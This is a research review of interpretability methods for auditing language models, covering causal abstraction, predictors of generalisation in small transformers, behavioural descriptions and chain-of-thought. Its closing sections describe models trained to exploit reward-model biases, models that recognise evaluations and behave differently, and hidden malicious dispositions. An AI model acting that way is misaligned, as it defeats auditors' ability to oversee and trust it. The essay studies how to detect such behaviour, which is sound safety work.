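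One reply is to allow only simple translations. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations matched the procedure well only after the model had learned the task, whereas the most flexible translation matched it almost perfectly throughout training. This makes the linear results look more trustworthy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A linear search will also miss anything the network represents non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements a procedure always depends on which translations we allow. They argue that we should choose translations based on what we want from the explanation, especially how well it generalises and predicts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a fixed network and diagram may have several valid translations.

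A better reply is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. The experiments with changed prompts are a similar test, since a translation that merely reproduced the training examples would be unlikely to predict errors with Chinese names. Such tests don't remove the problem, because flexible translations did work on new test examples that used familiar names.

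### A carry that the model doesn't use

Simple translations can mislead as well. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right, but searches limited to rotations failed to find a carry in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then allowed a slightly richer translation, which followed the rotation with a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. With this translation the swaps worked, and could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Judged by IIA alone, the model would appear to compute the carry step of column addition.

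Within the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving at right angles to it raised or lowered the model's answer by 10. The translation had joined these directions, so that information about the carry in one input raised or lowered the answer in the other. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. When they removed both coordinates, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, so the coordinates seem hardly necessary. They call this strong evidence rather than proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated. They could also link the same information about the carry to changes in the answer other than 10, which no method of addition would require.

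They deliberately produced the same effect in a language model with a billion parameters, by finding a "feature" that makes a verb plural when the subject is a woman. No competent speaker of English follows such a rule, and nobody would propose it as an account of the model. The carry is more worrying because a researcher would hope to find it.

A heuristic ensemble probably offers many opportunities for this mistake. Some of its rules respond to many different patterns in the input, and others raise or lower particular answers, so a search for almost any variable may find two directions to join. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that a high IIA is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. To certify a method, an auditor would also need to show that removing the variable damages the model's performance, and that an equally flexible search doesn't find variables we have no reason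 to expect in the model.

Predicting a model's errors requires less evidence than explaining how it reaches its answers. Huang and colleagues judged their variables by how well they predicted errors. If some of those variables turned out to be parasite features, the scores would still be valid, but a claim that the model reaches its answers through them would not hold.

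## Predicting unseen behaviour from internal signs that may not cause it

An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know what causes it. Liem and colleagues reported in 2005 that lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, works less well in people with red hair. Dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't make the drug work better, but an anaesthetist can still use hair colour to anticipate trouble. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues cite that study in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), where they looked for similar signs inside neural networks. They trained hundreds of small transformers that behaved almost identically on ordinary data, then used each model's activity on that data to predict how it would treat a new kind of data. They built on work such as *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that models with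 similar test scores can generalise very differently.

### Two rules for the same brackets

The main task was to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules could produce the labels. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every ordinary string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get a perfect score on these strings by learning either rule. The shifted strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but weren't nested, so only the counting rule accepted them.

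| String | Data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First bracket opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Ordinary | True | True | True |
| `(()(` | Ordinary | False | False | True |
| `))()` | Ordinary | False | False | False |
| `())(` | Shifted | True | False | True |
| `))((` | Shifted | True | False | False |

The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. They varied the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the model's error. All the models got at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings right.

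The models' scores on 1,000 shifted strings varied widely. Each score was the share of strings the model rejected, so a model that checked nesting perfectly would score 100 per cent and one that relied perfectly on counting would score 0. Sixty-six models scored 0, and 61 of them had only one layer. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90 per cent, but only three of them rejected every string. Changing just the starting weights or the order of the examples could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

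The view that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between, fits models with extreme scores better than those in the middle. Li and colleagues take the clusters of similar models as support for this view, but only 53 per cent of the models settled at a score of at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent, and the three-layer models were especially spread out.

### A heuristic that ordinary data don't reveal

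Eighteen models formed a separate cluster, scoring about 55 per cent and giving nearly identical answers on individual strings. They accepted a shifted string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. About 55 per cent of the shifted strings begin with a closing bracket, which explains the score.

These models can't have been using this heuristic alone on ordinary strings. It would accept every string that should pass, but also about half of those that should fail, giving an accuracy of about 75 per cent. The models scored at least 99 per cent, so they must have had another mechanism that gave the right answers on ordinary data but didn't decide the answers on shifted data.

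Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a leftover, or "vestigial", circuit. On this hypothesis, a model learns the first-bracket rule early in training and later learns to suppress it on ordinary strings, but the circuit survives and takes over on shifted ones. All 18 models had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the models trained that way. One-layer models with weight decay always ended up counting, as we would expect if weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seemed to pass through a first-bracket stage. The researchers could check individual judgements at only five saved points in training, but at those points one-layer models with scores close to 55 per cent almost always used the first-bracket rule.

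This is good evidence that the heuristic appears early and that weight decay removes it, but weaker evidence that the model suppresses it, because the researchers didn't isolate the circuit. A model that adds up partial rules could behave the same way without suppressing anything. Suppose unequal counts subtract 10 points from a string's score, while the first bracket adds one point if it opens and subtracts one if it closes. Ordinary strings with unequal counts then score −9 or −11, so the model rejects them. Ordinary strings with equal counts are always nested, so they begin with an opening bracket, score 1 and pass. A shifted string has equal counts, so its first bracket decides the answer. Replacing the first-bracket rule with a constant of one point would change no ordinary label, but it would turn the model into a pure counter.

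Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who tested one of these models only on ordinary strings would have no reason to suspect the heuristic. An auditor could miss the top range rule in the 30-rule adding model in the same way, but that example was designed to include the difference. Here the difference arose in training, and it applies to all the shifted strings rather than a rare exception.

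### What attention patterns predict

To find signs of nesting, the researchers looked at how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of a string, where the model gives its answer. They compared this with the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far:

d(j) = o(j) − c(j).

For `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A negative depth means the string has broken the nesting rule. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives all the positions with negative depth more attention than any of the others, or gives them all less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

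Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to positions with a negative depth. A sign-matching head does so only when the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attends more to positions with a non-negative depth. Among models with a hierarchical head on ordinary data, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type.

The researchers guessed that models with such heads would follow the nesting rule on shifted strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the shifted strings. But only 68 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore a reliable sign that a model will pass this test, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it will fail. The cut-off is generous, because a model that rejects 51 per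 cent of shifted strings counts as following the rule.

A second experiment covered 79 models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model has to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since in ordinary sentences these are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they differ. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

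Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that, on at least 80 per cent of ordinary sentences, gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 per cent of those 59 followed the main-clause rule, meaning that they mostly moved the main auxiliary in the shifted sentences. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85 per cent had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67 per cent, followed the rule. Finding the head raises an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model follows the rule from 67 to 76 per cent, and not finding it lowers the estimate to about 40 per cent.

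It isn't even clear that these heads detect the main auxiliary, because a head that attended to the first auxiliary would look the same in ordinary sentences. Lee and colleagues' hypothetical neuron for "doctor" or "male" presents the same problem. The heads can still be useful for forecasting, but ordinary data don't establish that their label is correct.

The revised version of the bracket study also tested the predictors on models the researchers hadn't used to fit them. In one test, they fit the predictors on 150 of the 270 models, chosen at random, and made predictions for the other 120. In another, they held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay. The scores below are AUC-ROC values for identifying models that follow the nesting rule (or the main-clause rule, in the English task), so guessing would score 0.5.

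| Basis for the prediction | Brackets, random split | Brackets, unseen training setting | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

In the random split, details of how each model was trained predicted its behaviour better than its internals did. Part of the task was easy because the split included the one-layer models, which never learned nesting and never had hierarchical heads. When the training setting was new, the training details were almost useless for prediction, but attention patterns still had modest predictive power.

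The five statistics include where a head's attention is centred along the string and the size of its largest weight. They don't measure depth, yet they did about as well as the heads that the researchers had chosen for their meaning. So the forecast doesn't seem to depend on understanding the attention pattern as a sign of nesting.

None of these predictors would warn an auditor about the first-bracket heuristic, because they only separate models that nest from models that don't.

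### Removing the patterns

If the hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, destroying their attention patterns should make the model follow the rule less. Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens and changed nothing else in the network. A model could in principle still apply the nesting rule, since Wen and colleagues had shown in 2023 that evenly spread attention is enough to check brackets.

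The ablation made models accept more of the shifted strings when their heads detected violations in those strings, as expected, but reject more when their heads matched signs. Sign matching was correlated with nesting about as strongly as violation detection was, but it interfered with the rule it predicted. The researchers got similar results when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

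In this comparison, however, the researchers classified heads by what they did on shifted strings, which an auditor making a forecast wouldn't have seen. When they classified heads by behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that matched signs on ordinary strings detected violations on shifted ones. The result shows that a predictive pattern can work against the behaviour it predicts, but not that the sign available in advance usually does.

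The sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so they don't seem to be leftovers like the first-bracket circuit. Li and colleagues conjecture that they are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on shifted strings. In the English models, ablation changed the average tendency to move the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models still got every ordinary sentence right.

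The effect of ablation also depended on the data. It greatly changed how the bracket models treated shifted strings, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate on ordinary data but become unreliable on shifted data. The low correlation isn't very surprising, since nearly all the effects on ordinary accuracy were small, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Still, an auditor who ran the ablation only on ordinary strings would probably conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered, which would be wrong for shifted strings.

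### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a feature causes the behaviour it predicts. Some hold that only features that cause a behaviour can predict it reliably, because a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour may stop doing so when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues' experiments support this view, since the variables that controlled a model's answers usually predicted its errors better than internal activity chosen without regard to its effects.

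Li and colleagues take the opposite position, which they call instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalism is the view that a theory needs to predict observations but needn't describe the hidden reality behind them. If hierarchical attention in some heads lets an auditor infer that a model will follow the nesting rule, they consider that attention pattern a good part of a scientific account of the model, even if the model doesn't use those heads to apply the rule.

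Causal findings can also fail on new data. Lee and colleagues list three common problems: an intervention may affect several behaviours at once, it may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may all seem to control the same behaviour. (Their paper thanks Naomi Saphra, one of Li's co-authors, for comments, so it isn't wholly independent of Li's work.) They also rate attention patterns as failing all three of their standards, which are that a test could refute a claim, that others could reproduce it, and that it predicts something new. The bracket experiments are a counterexample to the last rating, at least for tiny models.

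The two sets of experiments conflict less than the two positions do. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule. In the second case, a sign can work because the same training process produces both the sign and the rule. It should keep working for new models from that process, as long as nobody interferes with the connection. If a developer rewarded models for having hierarchical heads, for example, training might produce the heads without the rule, and the heads would no longer predict it. A cause is a safer basis for prediction in that situation. An auditor also needs to know the cause to change the behaviour, since removing a mere sign may do nothing or, as with the sign-matching heads, have the opposite of the intended effect.

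An opportunity to use a heuristic isn't a reliable sign that a model will use it, either. Lee and colleagues cite Srikanth and Rudinger's work on natural language inference, where models trained on data that allowed the single-sentence shortcut didn't necessarily rely on it.

The greatest practical difficulty is that establishing a sign requires many comparable models whose behaviour on shifted data is known. Training the bracket models, along with some networks of another type, took about 25 hours on one high-end processor, but developers usually train a large language model only once. An auditor might look for signs in smaller models trained with the same recipe, but Li and colleagues warn that larger models vary less from one random start to another and depend less on individual heads, so a sign found in small models may not carry over. Li and colleagues also knew in advance which two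 rules to look for, whereas nobody can list the ways a model might generalise when a skill depends on thousands of heuristics.

An auditor who has the shifted data can usually run the model on them, which takes less work than reading its attention patterns and gives a better answer. An internal sign is useful mainly when direct tests are impossible or misleading, for instance because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. But in those cases it is also harder to find out how the comparison models behave, and so harder to check that the sign works.

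Even a sign that predicted behaviour perfectly wouldn't show which method a model uses. A model with hierarchical heads probably rejects most shifted strings, but the heads don't reveal how it does so, and some models without such heads reject them too. The forecast also describes only a tendency. All but three of the 270 models accepted at least one string that the nesting rule forbids, so certifying that a model "uses the nesting rule" on every string would nearly always have been wrong.

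### A test with olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that will test whether such predictions work for capable models. Each entrant's program receives a mathematical problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as rewording it or adding irrelevant details. The program must predict whether the model would still answer correctly after such changes. It may use the model's weights, internal activity, token probabilities or any statistic of its outputs.

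The 180 problems come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems, and from Japanese and American contests for people. Of these, 150 are for training, and the organisers keep the other 30 private for the final test. To produce variants, mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that computes the answer. In one geometry problem, a triangle's side lengths become inputs, and the program computes the new answer when they change. Other variants rename the quantities, introduce typing errors, move the problem to a different setting or remove a premise so that it has no solution.

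The organisers report that rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100 to 60 per cent, and that typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. They give these as examples, so the figures don't show how often such failures happen.

The labels come from running the models on the variants. The formula in the competition paper counts a model as non-robust on a problem only if it fails on a majority of the variants. A model that failed on 40 per cent would therefore count as robust, although the organisers intend to leave out unclear cases. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, has a stricter definition. It requires a robust model to pass all the checks, and a single verified "spurious pattern" makes the model non-robust. Both definitions are based on results, so a "robust" label doesn't show which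 method the model used.

The organisers have tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of the problem classified up to 58 per cent of cases correctly (±7.5 points). A classifier that uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons got up to 69 per cent (±10 points). Guessing would get 50 per cent. These preliminary figures come from a sample of the validation data, and the probe's score is from its best-performing layer, so it may be hardly better than guessing. Neither method identifies a cause of the model's answers. No final results had appeared by early October 2026, and Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December.

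The competition avoids needing hundreds of models by pairing each problem with each model. With at least eight models, 150 training problems give about 1,200 labelled cases, and the 30 private problems give 240 more. An auditor of one large model could do something similar by collecting many problems instead of many models. But the public validation data will include every type of model in the private test, so a winning method will have been shown to recognise fragile answers to new problems only from familiar types of model. It could still fail on a new type. It will also have to compete with the much simpler approach of rewording the problem a few times and seeing whether the answer changes. The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem alone will seldom be enough to distinguish robust answers from fragile ones, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption.

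## Describing what a model tends to do instead of how it does it

An auditor can build a whole account of a model without knowing its internals, by rewording problems and watching the answers. A behavioural description attributes a stable tendency, belief or aim to a model because doing so helps predict what it will do. Examples include "it refuses to help with weapons" and "it tries to please whoever marks its answers". Neither mentions neurons or rules, so either could be true of a model with a single procedure or of one with thousands of heuristics.

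### When a pattern in behaviour is real

Someone playing against a chess computer usually predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win, not by tracing its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of describing a system, and *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a test for whether such a description picks out anything real. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, even if it needs a supplement for the details it gets wrong.

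Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and either answers or refuses each one. A complete record takes 1,000 bits, one per request. A reader who can tell which requests are harmful can replace the record with "it refuses the harmful ones" and a list of exceptions. Identifying one request in 1,000 takes about ten bits, so listing ten exceptions takes about 100 bits, and the description is roughly a tenth as long as the record. With 100 exceptions, a list of this kind would be about as long as the record.

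Dennett's test does not depend on how the model produces its answers, so a tendency can be real even if the shortest faithful description of the mechanism is a list of thousands of rules.

For an auditor, the most serious objection is that a description can fit all the recorded behaviour and fail on the next request. "It refuses harmful requests" and "it refuses harmful requests when it detects a test" shorten a record of test results about equally well. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour without any deeper fact to settle which was right. This matters to an auditor when the patterns lead to different predictions, as these two do about the model's behaviour after release. Dennett could reply that the relevant data include what the model would do in situations nobody has tried, and that only one of the two descriptions fits all of those. But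 the auditor doesn't have those data, so they need another reason to expect the pattern to continue.

### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside models are working at the wrong level. To find beliefs, researchers often train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they treat the pattern it relies on as a candidate for belief.

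Friedman and Duede object that the same pattern could be an acceptance rather than a belief. Acceptance is the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, as a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, someone has to change the evidence or the stakes and see how the pattern responds, which training a probe on a fixed set of labelled sentences doesn't do.

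They also draw on a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues, which gives an example of how observing behaviour can guide the search for a mechanism. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming one another, and scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. The scientists later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

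Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's prompts, tools, training and conversation history, and to use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Their example of a useful prediction that requires no internal evidence draws on earlier work by Duede and others, which found that text containing hallucinations (made-up claims) is measurably more story-like, so an unusually story-like answer deserves an extra check.

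Friedman and Duede acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal, which is that behaviour in one context need not hold in another, so each conclusion extends only as far as the tests. They rightly consider this caution a virtue, but it leaves an auditor unable to predict behaviour on inputs unlike those tested. A severe test is also hard to design for a model that may detect that it is being tested. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal evidence, and they want to combine it with behavioural tests. Their argument is strong support for starting with behavioural tests but much weaker support for relying on them alone.

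### Why a tendency can hold, and where it breaks

A shop can reliably refuse to sell alcohol to children even if none of its staff follows a proper procedure. One assistant turns away anyone in school uniform, another knows the local families, and a third is suspicious of customers who pay in coins. The manager corrects whoever makes a mistake, so their different habits now give the same result. An inspector who sends in 50 local pupils after school sees all 50 refused and can safely predict that the next one will be too.

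Training adjusts a model's heuristics according to the model's output, so rules that respond to quite different patterns can all end up making a refusal more likely. If a few fail, the others still produce one. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall even when entire layers are removed. They conclude that researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual components, an approach called representation engineering.

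A tendency that survives the loss of a few parts may still fail on new inputs. If a 16-year-old on holiday came into the shop in August, wearing ordinary clothes and paying by card, all three assistants would serve her. Their habits seemed independent, but they all relied on conditions that held during the school term. A model's tendency is likewise most likely to fail where training never corrected the result or where one change disables many rules at once. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compression loses edge cases, and this warning applies to descriptions of tendencies as much as to descriptions of circuits.

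A model's tendencies can change during a long conversation. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which language models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated such a question or read about it, their stated views shifted significantly and their choices also shifted. An auditor who had tested only the start of a conversation would have missed these changes.

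### Orbits without a law of gravity

If a general rule governs a model's behaviour, the model should be able to use that rule on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. It could have done so by using Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

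m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict force. They supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system, and the model predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of simulated solar systems, and three of the five formulas ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a comparison method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

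Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence against a single law is stronger than the evidence for five separate ones, because a search for a formula will return something even when the predictions follow no formula. The failure shows only that a little extra training didn't lead the model to use Newton's law, so the model may still contain some trace of it.

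They found a similar gap in models trained on Othello. They invented 100 small tasks, each giving every board position a random label of 0 or 1, and trained copies of each model on 100 examples per task. A model that organises games by the state of the board should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, which runs from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no such training scored 0.71. For giving different labels to different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training on Othello but also got worse on the second.

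The models tended to mistakenly treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. The models' behaviour is therefore better described as keeping track of which moves are legal next than as knowing the board, although both descriptions fit a record of legal moves.

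In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the result for orbits depends on the training method. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. Their model therefore had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on exact coordinates and added random noise so that the models learned to handle their own small errors.

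They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes on the model's activity explained about 99.8 per cent of the variation in the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. With just the last two positions, the probes explained about 90 per cent for the ellipse and 99.9 per cent for the force. The first kind of model seems to continue a curve, in line with Johannes Kepler's account of elliptical orbits, while the second seems to calculate a force, as Newton did. The curve-fitting models were more accurate over long stretches, so an auditor who chose by test accuracy would have picked the models that relied less on force.

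Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based models would do better in situations unlike their training data, but they didn't test either kind on a new task. Their setting was also simpler, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulation and the force therefore depended only on the planet's position. Their results show that a small change in design can alter which quantities a model represents, but not that the model would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

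### Short programs that reproduce mistakes

Wrong answers can reveal a rule that isn't apparent from right answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver has to work out the rule behind a few example transformations and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. People's most frequent wrong answer fits a program that turns the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

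The researchers started with a correct program for each puzzle and asked a language model to change up to eight lines so that the program would give a particular wrong answer. They ran each candidate and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing up to two squares to differ in larger grids. They reproduced 63 per cent of the mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B made at its lowest reasoning setting, 54 per cent of those it made at its highest, and 51 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's mistakes. Most of the programs they found for GPT-OSS-120B at the lowest setting reproduced none of the puzzle's examples.

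This suggests that many of the mistakes are systematic, but it doesn't establish which rule a model used. When the researchers created 148 mistakes from known programs, their method found a matching program for nearly all of them but recovered the original in only about two-thirds of cases, because different programs can give the same output. They also fitted each program to an answer they already had. An auditor could use such a program to predict mistakes on new grids, then check whether the model made them. Even if it did, the program would describe the rule that the answers follow without explaining how the model's neurons produce them.

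### Written reasoning as the missing procedure

Both of these models write out a long series of steps before they answer. These steps might seem to supply the single procedure that researchers haven't found in the neurons. If a model adds two long numbers by writing down each column and carry, an auditor can check the method line by line.

A model may write out its steps and still rely on heuristics for each one. Writing out the steps can help because it breaks an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts. A particular 20-digit sum may never appear in a model's training data, but every sum of two single digits appears many times. Errors still accumulate with each step. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 20 steps will be right about 98 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, that falls to about 82 per cent. The model also has to choose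 the right step each time, and the written steps don't guarantee that it will make the same choice on a new problem.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that such text reflects statistical regularities in the training data and that nothing forces it to be logically consistent. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context x and returns a probability for each possible next token. He then proposes a measure of how stable the model is when someone rewrites a prompt without changing its logic. If t(x) is the rewritten prompt, the model is stable to within ε if

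distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

for every rewriting t of the chosen kind. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, but 0.7 and 0.3 after the rewriting. The distance is then 0.2.

Højer's description doesn't settle whether a model reasons, because it also fits a pocket calculator, which takes an input of limited length and returns an output. The measure is more useful than the argument, because a small ε across many rewritings would support a prediction that an answer will stay the same under similar changes. It wouldn't show that the model's method is sound, since a model that always made the same mistake would be perfectly stable. Højer accepts that the measure would only illustrate the stability of the kernel.

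The text may also fail to match the computation behind it. Claude's explanations of how it adds, for instance, have little to do with the parallel pathways that produce its sums. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped to produce it, but steps written beforehand can help, because the model reads them as it continues. An auditor can test whether they do by changing a written carry from 1 to 0 and seeing whether the next digit changes to match. If it reliably does, that is causal evidence that the model uses the written method, at least on sums like those tested. Some written steps seem to help for other reasons. Højer cites a study by Stechly and colleagues in which meaningless steps improved performance on certain tasks. Auditors also can't assume that the text will remain informative, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to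 monitor.

### What developers' audits support

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether auditors could discover an aim that developers had deliberately given a model. The researchers taught the model about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. A single description, that the model does whatever it believes reward models favour, therefore predicted its behaviour beyond the training examples.

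Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three discovered it, using methods including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data, didn't discover the aim. The study suggests that auditors can find a model's aim and use it to make predictions, but it doesn't show how the model works out what a reward model would score highly. It also gives little support to claims that a model has no such aim, because the model the teams examined had one.

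In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a tool for reading concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not mention. Suppose h is the model's activity at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

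J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying any activity at that layer by J and then applying the model's usual last step ranks the words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the effect of a particular context.

In safety tests, the tool showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Removing the corresponding patterns could expose hidden malicious behaviour. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the tool showed "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick". Such words give an auditor reason to predict trouble and run further tests. But the researchers already knew what they had trained into these two models, which makes the words easier to interpret than they would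 be in an ordinary audit.

The researchers also have causal evidence that these patterns affect behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the patterns added by this training largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that a tendency can depend on a shared representation, which would make the tendency easier to monitor than one spread over unrelated rules.

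*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's verbalisable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so part of its processing bypasses that pattern. An auditor who certified that the model uses this pattern to choose its language would correctly predict its answers to the questions but not the language of its continuation.

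A claim that something is absent from the model would be even harder to support. The verbalisable patterns account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activity at any layer, and they normally exclude routine information, such as the number of characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues also say that their tool captures the patterns only approximately and incompletely. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. If no alarming word appears, the auditor has some evidence that the model isn't deliberating about a harmful plan in a form it could put into words. But a harmful habit that works like the continuation in Spanish might never appear in the tool's readings.
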